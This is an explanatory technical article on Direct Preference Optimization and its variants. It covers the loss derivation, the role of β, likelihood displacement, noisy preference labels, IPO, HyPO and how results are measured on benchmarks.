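# Variants of Direct Preference Optimization for stable training and noisy preference data

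## What is DPO, and what does its loss reward?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and its loss fits into a few lines of code. However, the trained model can drift far from the starting model, and DPO also learns from wrongly labelled pairs, so researchers have proposed many variants.

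### Preference pairs and the reference model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Pretraining on large corpora teaches it which continuations are likely, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it on good example answers so that it follows instructions. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that supervised fine-tuning uses only correct responses, so the model gets no signal about bad ones.

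Preference pairs supply that signal. A pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "winning", l for "losing"). The label can come from a person, another model or an automatic check. Comparisons are easier to give than scores. A rater who can't tell whether an answer deserves a 7 or an 8 can often say which of two answers is better (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

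DPO uses two copies of the fine-tuned model. Training updates one, the policy π, and the other, the reference model π_ref, stays frozen. For a response y to a prompt x, the log-ratio log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) measures how much the response's probability has changed since training began. It starts at 0. A log-ratio of +2 means that the policy now gives the response about 7.4 times its original probability, and −3 means about a twentieth.

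### From a reward to a loss

RLHF starts from the assumption that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that judges tend to pick the response with the higher reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns this into a probability:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. The model therefore allows for some disagreement among judges. Zhao cautions that real labels also reflect fatigue, instructions, expertise and differences in values, and that the formula is useful mainly because it yields a simple loss.

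In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the pairs with this formula. They then train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over responses that the policy itself writes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over samples from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order matters. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reverse KL, averages over the policy's own samples and grows when the policy often writes things that the reference model would hardly ever write. KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward KL, averages over the reference model's samples and grows when the policy has stopped writing things that the reference model writes often.

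The penalty in the RLHF objective is the reverse KL, weighted by β. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The reinforcement-learning stage is expensive. By Xiao and colleagues' count it keeps four models loaded: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a "critic" that estimates future reward. DPO avoids all this through a piece of algebra, which begins with the exact solution of the objective above. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

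log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β.

Now define a new distribution, which tilts the reference model towards responses with a high reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy.

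For example, suppose there are only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. Under the formula, the best policy picks the better response 52% of the time with β = 10, 73% of the time with β = 1, and practically always with β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute π_r directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

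r(x, y) = β · [log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

The reward of a response is β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both and cancels. What remains is the margin:

margin = β · [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l].

Each half of the margin, β times a log-ratio, is the implicit reward of that response. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this way of writing the reward costs no generality: for every reward function there is an implicit reward that produces the same preferences and the same best policy, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. DPO puts the trainable policy in the place of π_r and maximises the likelihood of the observed labels. The loss for one pair is

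−log σ(margin),

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

The DPO loss has no explicit KL penalty. The penalty affects training only through the reference model and β, and the loss computes log-ratios only for the two responses in each pair. The original penalty was an average over the policy's own samples, which DPO does not use in training.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each training step. For one pair it is

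−β · σ(−margin) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(−margin) weights the pair. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favor the rejected response, 0.5 when they are equal, and close to 0 when they strongly favor the chosen response.

If β = 0.1 and a pair's chosen response has reached a log-ratio of +2 while its rejected response has fallen to −3, the gap is 5, and multiplying it by β gives a margin of 0.5. The table compares this pair with the start of training and a third case.

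| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Worked pair | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Same gap, both lower | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

In the last row, the chosen response has lost almost two thirds of its original probability, yet the loss is the same as in the row above. This is because DPO rewards a wider gap between the two responses, measured against the reference model, rather than a high probability for the chosen response. The loss keeps falling however large the gap gets, and only the pair's shrinking weight slows further widening.

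The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They attribute this to the unconstrained pressure to make rejected responses less likely.

DPO looked stable in its first experiments. When the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, at every level of KL. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's best result. These experiments used models of at most six billion parameters and hardly tuned β, so they left open how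 DPO would behave in other settings.

### The two roles of β

β is usually set to 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, who used 0.5 for summarisation. Its first role, which follows from the derivation, is to scale the gap between the log-ratios to give the margin. To reach the margin of 0.5 in the example, the gap must be 5 at β = 0.1, 1 at β = 0.5 and 50 at β = 0.01. With a smaller β, the model must therefore move further from the reference model to reach the same margin. The same β weights the KL penalty in RLHF. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) equivalently describes it as the inverse temperature of a classifier that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses.

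β also multiplies the gradient, so it scales the size of every step. At the start of training, when the margin is 0, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −β/2. Halving β therefore halves the first step, much as halving the learning rate would.

The two roles of β have opposite effects on how far the policy drifts. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, changing only β. The policy barely moved at the smallest values, although the smallest β should have produced the largest KL if β only penalized drift. The final KL peaked at an intermediate β, with 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov's explanation is that training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient drops below some threshold τ, so training never gets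 going if β/2 is already below τ.

It is less clear how much this matters at ordinary settings. The customary β of 0.1 is far above the peak value in Kruzhilov's runs, in a range where a larger β does keep the policy closer to the reference model, and the adaptive optimisers that most people use partly hide the effect. At any setting, however, comparing loss curves from runs with different β reveals little about which policy has moved further, because the loss depends on β and the gap only through their product. A gap of 5 at β = 0.1 and a gap of 50 at β = 0.01 both give a loss of 0.474, and Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL differed several-fold.

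### Stability and robustness

Variants of DPO have two goals, stability and robustness, which papers often conflate. Training is stable if the policy does not drift arbitrarily far from the reference model or collapse into degenerate text, and if good results do not depend on one particular choice of hyperparameters. A method is robust if mislabeled or low-quality preference pairs do little harm. Stable training does not prevent the policy from learning wrong labels, and a method that tolerates wrong labels can still fail when the learning rate changes slightly.

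*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) reports a case of fragile training in which the model judged its own answers to build the preference pairs. With the standard β = 0.1, the model solved 5.06% of problems at the first attempt. The best configuration, with β = 5, reached 13.56%, which was still below supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that noise in the self-made labels may explain why such a large β was needed. If so, poor robustness to noise showed up as poor stability, and no one could have distinguished the two from a single score.

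Researchers usually test robustness by swapping the labels of a known share of pairs, the flip rate ε, and measuring how much worse the trained model gets. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), for example, flips 20% of the labels and reports the fall in win rate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) cites earlier findings that real preference data also contain a non-negligible share of wrong labels and that results worsen as the share rises. The size of the fall needs to be read alongside the model's performance when trained on clean labels, since a method that learns little from clean labels may show only a small fall.

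### How researchers measure the results

Most papers on DPO variants report a win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity with the baseline.

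The judge favors long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the same model's win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length difference to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% in the same test. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. But length still affects the corrected win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved it between 23% and 29% for a single DPO-trained model by changing only the requested length. A lead of two or three points for a new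 loss could therefore come from a change in answer length.

Arena-Hard-Auto, usually called Arena-Hard, uses harder questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts down to 500 that call for specific knowledge and problem-solving. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 in both orders, because judges also favour one position. Asking a Llama model for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, but the gain disappeared once Li and colleagues controlled for length and formatting. They also found that a GPT-4 judge ranks GPT models slightly higher than people do.

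Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs outside the training set for which the margin is positive, meaning that the implicit rewards agree with the label. It needs no judge, and guessing gives 50%. Reported figures are often modest. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports 63.3% for plain DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic HH, a public collection of about 170,000 dialogues with human preference labels. Part of the shortfall must come from the labels, because people often disagree about which response is better. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from DPO and PPO, two people agreed only 65% of the time. Held-out accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the policy's own responses, because it scores only responses that someone else wrote.

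KL to the reference model is the most direct measure of drift. Computing it exactly would require summing over all possible texts, so researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that this estimate is correct on average but so noisy that it can be negative, which true KL never is. Their alternative computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position of a sampled response and adds up the results. It is also correct on average, and its variance is never larger than the first estimate's. Some papers report KL per token and others per response, and the two can differ by a factor of hundreds for long answers.

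*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts DPO variants by the component of the loss they change. Fixes for drift and bad labels can act in five places: a term added to the loss, β, individual tokens, the treatment of whole pairs, or the dataset before training.

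## Why does DPO drift, and why do wrong labels hurt it?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training while the loss also falls. Probabilities sum to one, so the probability the two responses lose must go to responses outside the pair, and the loss has no term for those. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

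### Where the lost probability goes

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, multiple training examples or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations with as small a task as possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered in a single token whether it agreed. After fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

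| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Contrary answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability shifted to harmless spelling variants, such as "yes" in lower case. When they were near-synonyms, it often shifted to the opposite answer. For example, models trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to say "Yes". Results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, so displacement can occur without any of the conditions that the earlier papers had given as its causes.

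The explanation lies in how a language model scores its next token. It stores one vector per token, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the model's current hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two have in common cancels. As a toy example, suppose that each vector is a single number: +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Training "No" over "Never" then moves the hidden state in the direction −2 − (−3) = +1. A step of size 1 raises the score of "Yes" by 2 and lowers "No" by 2 and "Never" by 3. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. (Real training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which works in favor of "No".)

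For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. If H_w is the sum of the hidden states along the chosen response and H_l the sum along the rejected one, the score is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

short for centered hidden embedding similarity. A higher score predicts more displacement. To check this, they sorted the pairs of UltraFeedback, a large collection of responses that a language model had rated, and trained separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points of the ranking. The order of the scores matched the order of displacement exactly, and the chosen responses in the lowest-scoring sets became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other and which an earlier paper had suggested as a predictor, did not predict displacement.

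Razin and colleagues' most worrying result is that DPO can make models refuse fewer unsafe requests even when it trains them to prefer refusals. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and marked refusals as better than compliance. A reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so most pairs ranked one refusal above another, like "No" over "Never". After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, because the training data rewarded only refusal. Similarity between the responses seems to be the cause, since the refusal rate rose when they kept only the 5% of pairs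 with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length).

This case was unusually bad because pairing two of a model's own refusals makes the chosen and rejected responses very similar. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction tuning that displacement is often benign there, but it is common. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue.

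### When falling likelihood is a good sign

If neither response in a pair is very good, a better model should write both of them less often. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how DPO can find a better response that never appears in the data. Its example has three possible responses, each described by two features: y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (½, ½) and y₃ = (0, 1). The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the dataset compares only y₁ and y₂.

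Suppose the reward is 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, so that y₁, y₂ and y₃ have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (Song and colleagues print the weights the other way round, which would make y₃ the worst response instead of the best.) From the comparisons, DPO learns that y₂ is worth 4.5 more than y₁. Since y₃ differs from y₂ by the same amount in each feature as y₂ differs from y₁, a model whose score is linear in the features must also rate y₃ 4.5 above y₂. With β = 1, the best policy is as follows.

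| Response | In the data? | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | yes, usually rejected | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| y₂ | yes, usually chosen | 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| y₃ | no | 10 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

The chosen response has lost 97% of its probability, and the policy is much better as a result. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from the first 50 responses. The preferred responses became less likely, while the best response, which was not in the data, became more likely. Online reinforcement learning did the same.

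The result depends on the shared features. When Song and colleagues treated 500 responses as unrelated and trained on pairs from only half of them, DPO still moved probability to the unseen half, although the data contained no information about which of those responses were good. Language models do generalise between responses, but not always in the right direction. Preferring "No" over "Never" is also a case of extrapolation, because continuing in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one leads to "Yes". A falling log-probability for the chosen response therefore does not show whether the displacement is benign. Finding out requires sampling from the policy and reading its responses.

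### Why β cannot restrain a one-sided preference

In Song and colleagues' example, occasional disagreement keeps the probabilities away from zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges pick the worse response about 1% of the time when the reward gap is 4.5. In general, if judges prefer y_w to y_l in a share p of comparisons, the average DPO loss for the pair is lowest at a margin of log(p / (1 − p)). This is 1.4 for p = 80% and 4.6 for p = 99%. For p = 100%, the loss has no finite optimum and keeps pushing the margin towards infinity.

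Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that β then no longer works as a penalty. An infinite margin requires an infinite gap in log-ratios at any β, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability. One-sided preferences are also normal in practice. Even if 80% of people would prefer y_w, the few labels in a dataset may all agree, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous.

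RLHF has the same problem in theory, since a reward model would also need an infinite reward gap to fit a unanimous preference. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite, so the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

Drift also stays finite in real DPO runs, because the shrinking weights slow it and training usually ends after a few passes over the data. The drift therefore depends on the number of steps and the learning rate as well as β. Training for longer on the same data, with the same β, should move the policy further from the reference model.

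The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). They replace the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. A probability can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference leads to a finite optimum. The loss for one pair becomes

(log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l − 1/(2β))².

IPO trains the gap toward a fixed target instead of widening it without end, and if the gap overshoots, the gradient pulls it back. The target is 5 for β = 0.1 and 0.5 for β = 1. When the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses and one always wins, DPO's optimal policy produces the winner 100% of the time at every β. IPO's produces it 99% of the time with β = 0.1, 62% with β = 1 and 51% with β = 10.

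Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this by training small policies over three responses for 18,000 steps. When one response had won all its comparisons, DPO gave it almost all the probability at every β they tried, and when a response had never won, DPO eliminated it. They consider the second case more common in real data because most possible responses appear rarely or only once, so never having won is weak evidence against them. IPO kept the policy near the reference model when β was large. However, these experiments did not use a language model.

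IPO leaves other problems unsolved. Its loss still depends only on the gap, so log-ratios of +2 and −3 meet the target of 5, and so do −1 and −6. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too. The target is also the same for every pair, whether the chosen response is far better or barely better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is also relative to the reference model. If the reference model's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, a gap of 5 brings the IPO loss to zero but leaves the rejected response's log-probability 3 higher under the policy.

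### The pull of a wrong label

Unanimous labels cause drift even when they are right. A wrong label does more damage, because the weight σ(−margin) is largest where the policy disagrees with the label. This makes sense for a correctly labelled pair that the model has not yet learnt, but a mislabelled pair with the same margin gets the same weight.

Suppose a model has learnt a preference well enough to give correctly labelled pairs a margin of +2. Such a pair has a weight of 0.12. Swapping its labels would make the margin −2 and the weight 0.88, more than seven times as large. The table shows how this changes during training when 10% of the labels are wrong.

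| Margin of a correct pair | Weight, correct pair | Weight, flipped twin | Flipped pairs' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 69% |

At the start, the wrong labels have influence in proportion to their number. When the margin reaches 2, they carry almost half the total weight, and at about 2.2 they balance the correct labels. If the model can't distinguish the flipped pairs from the others, learning stalls there. With more noise, it stalls at a lower margin, 1.4 for a flip rate of 20% and 0.4 for 40%. If the model is large enough to memorise individual pairs, it can go on to fit the wrong labels one by one.

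In robust statistics, a loss is called "redescending" if an example's influence fades to zero as the example becomes more extreme. The weight in DPO grows instead. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) shows that even robust DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, lacks the redescending property. IPO lacks it too, because under its squared loss an example's influence grows without limit as the example gets further from its target. If the target is 5, a correct pair that has reached it has no influence, while the same pair with its label flipped sits at −5, which is 10 away from the target.

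How much wrong labels hurt depends on the noise rate. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that, below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points on two tasks. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This is roughly as expected, since correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 80 percentage points at a noise rate of 10%, but by only 20 at 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise but made the model worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

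### Flipped labels, near-ties and poor winners

"Noise" covers several defects that need different treatment. A flipped label, which marks the worse response as chosen, may result from carelessness, fatigue or a systematic bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bias toward long answers and toward fluent but wrong ones, as well as standards that shift during a labelling project. Random mistakes partly cancel over a large dataset, but a shared bias remains, and the model learns it as if it were a real preference.

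Neither label is wrong for a near-tie, because the two responses are about equally good or because different users want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one reader welcomes and another finds too long. The label on such a pair is close to random, but DPO trains on it as if everyone had agreed on it, and tries to widen the margin as far as for any other pair. Near-ties can also cause displacement if the two responses are similar in the model's hidden states, as with the pairs of refusals.

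In the remaining case, the label is right, but the chosen response is only the better of two poor ones. In some of Razin and colleagues' safety pairs, both responses complied with the unsafe request, and training on these pairs alone also lowered the refusal rate. A loss that corrects for flipped labels can't help here, because the labels are correct.

### How common are wrong labels?

Nobody knows the true flip rate of a real dataset, because measuring it would require knowing the right labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites reports of more than 20% noise in many datasets. Other estimates compare the labels with a trained model's predictions. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in two datasets and counted the pairs where the model's predictions disagreed with those labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab,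 a program that flags probable labelling errors.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Estimated noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | people | 25% | *RLTHF* |
| Anthropic HH | people | 39% | Pan and colleagues |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | people | 20% | *RLTHF* |
| SHP | people | 48% | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.1% | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% | Pan and colleagues |
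| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language model | 1.4% | Pan and colleagues |

The two figures for Anthropic HH show how much the estimate depends on the method. Pan and colleagues judged each response on its own, which makes it hard to tell whether it won its comparison, so their 39% and 48% are probably too high as flip rates. The low figures may be too low, because a model trained on consistently biased labels will learn the bias. Still, some of the labels that conflict with the model's predictions seem to be wrong. When *RLTHF* flipped the labels that conflicted with its reward model, DPO improved more over the fine-tuned model on both datasets than it had with the original labels.

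People also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to responses to similar prompts, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent in more than half of these comparisons in the PRISM dataset and in about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Some of the differences may have been justified, since the prompts were not identical.

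Agreement between people is easier to measure, but it doesn't separate errors from ties. Rafailov and colleagues measured 65% agreement between two people on summaries. If every pair has a right answer and each person independently errs at a rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives an ε of about 23%. But agreement would also be 65% if nobody made mistakes and 70% of the pairs were exact ties, on which people agree half the time by chance. Better labels would repair the dataset in the first case, but in the second there would be nothing to correct, and the remedy would be to stop DPO from widening the margin on ties.

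## What does an explicit KL penalty add?

The DPO loss has no explicit KL penalty. This would do no harm if training matched the log-ratio of every possible response to its reward, but the dataset covers only a tiny share of possible responses, and probability can accumulate on the others without raising the loss. Several methods therefore add an explicit penalty or replace the implicit one. They differ in the divergence they use and the source of the responses they measure it on.

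### How KL can grow while the loss stands still

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001. The dataset compares only the first two. During training the policy moves to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Both stored responses now have a log-ratio of −0.22, so the gap between them is zero and the DPO loss is 0.693, the same as at the start. But the policy writes the third response 200 times as often as before. The reverse KL is

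0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × log 200 ≈ 0.88.

In the table, this policy stays fixed while the third response becomes less likely under the reference model, which splits the remaining probability equally between the other two.

| Reference probability of the third response | DPO loss | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.693 | 2.26 | 0.22 |
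| 1 in 1 billion | 0.693 | 3.64 | 0.22 |

Each further factor of 1,000 adds about 1.4 to the reverse KL, without limit, but doesn't change the loss. The forward KL hardly changes, because the third response almost never appears among the reference model's samples.

Song and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume that DPO has worked well on the data, meaning that the policy's implicit rewards are close to the true rewards on average over the reference model's responses. A policy can satisfy this assumption and still have an infinite reverse KL if there is a response the reference model never produces. In their construction, the policy's implicit rewards are slightly too low for the two responses the reference model does produce, which leaves a little probability for a third that it never produces. IPO has the same weakness even at the exact minimum of its loss.

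The theorem shows that such policies exist, which is weaker than showing that training finds them. A real language model also gives every text some probability, so its KL is never infinite. But most texts of a few hundred tokens are so improbable under the reference model that this makes little practical difference.

RLHF avoids this because developers usually clip or normalise the rewards. Song and colleagues show that if all rewards lie between −R and R, the best policy under the RLHF objective has a reverse KL of at most 2R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is 20, which is loose, but DPO has no such bound.

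The ceiling affects how well a policy can perform when the learned rewards contain errors. An error on a rare response does little harm if the response stays rare. The harm grows with the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is how many times more often the policy writes the response than the reference model does. Song and colleagues' guarantee for RLHF depends on the largest ratio among policies below the KL ceiling, while their guarantee for DPO depends on the largest ratio among all policies, which can be very large.

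### HyPO: measuring KL on fresh samples

The obvious repair is to put the missing average back. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose, minimises

−log σ(margin) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the DPO loss on stored pairs. The second estimates the reverse KL from the log-ratios of new responses, which the policy generates at every training step for prompts from the dataset. These responses need no labels, and HyPO needs no reward model or critic. In theory, the penalty replaces a hard limit of 2R/β on the KL that would give DPO a guarantee like that of RLHF. Since R is unknown in practice, λ has to be tuned.

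Computing the gradient of the penalty takes some care. Simply differentiating the log-ratios of the sampled responses gives a gradient that averages to zero, because it ignores the fact that training also changes which responses the policy samples. The correct gradient is the average of

(log-ratio of y) · ∇log π(y|x)

over the policy's samples. HyPO obtains it by multiplying log π(y|x) by the log-ratio and applying a "stop-gradient" to the latter, which means that the software treats the log-ratio as a constant. In the three-response example, the third response has a log-ratio of 5.3, so the penalty pushes it down hard. The other two have log-ratios of −0.22 and get a slight push up. To reduce noise, Song and colleagues draw two responses per prompt and use each one's log-ratio as a baseline for the other.

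The first test of HyPO used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts and summaries, and two sizes of the Pythia model. The table gives averages over three runs, with win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
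| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

HyPO clearly lowers KL relative to DPO at both model sizes, and its KL also stayed below DPO's when Song and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five passes over the data instead of one. The gain in quality is less certain. At 1.4 billion parameters, win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs, and at 2.8 billion, the two methods' reward-model scores differed by less than their spread.

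Both methods used β = 0.05, and HyPO used λ = 0.0001. The comparison therefore shows that a penalty helps at this β, but not that it works better than running DPO with a larger β, a lower learning rate or earlier stopping. Any of these might also have reduced the KL.

The second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores answers in two-turn conversations on a 10-point scale, the model's average fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO but was 8.09 after HyPO. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the DPO and HyPO models' averages were within 0.2 points of each other.

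To save computation in this experiment, Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of the network, so it is unclear how either method would behave if all the weights were trained. They also added a length penalty to HyPO's sampled responses but gave DPO no comparable penalty, so a change in answer length could account for the 2.3-point lead.

Sampling is also slow, because a language model generates one token at a time, whereas it can score a stored response in a single pass. On TL;DR, training took one to two hours with DPO and four to five with HyPO. In the chat experiment, it took three hours with DPO and 18 with HyPO. Despite the extra training time, HyPO's win rate on TL;DR is still below PPO's. One possible reason, according to Song and colleagues, is that a separate reward model generalises better to new responses than the implicit rewards do. HyPO uses its fresh samples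 only to estimate the KL penalty, so they provide no information about which new responses are good.

### One name for several losses

"KL-regularised DPO" could describe HyPO or several other losses that behave quite differently. It could also describe plain DPO, which is derived from a KL-penalised objective. KLDPO, a method for unreliable data, centres its KL ball on the distribution of the preference data instead of on the reference model. The table lists the versions that restrain the policy.

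| Method | Divergence | Responses on which training measures it | New text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | reverse KL | the policy's own | at every step |
| DPO plus forward KL | forward KL | the reference model's | at most once |
| TDPO | forward KL, token by token | the stored pairs | none |
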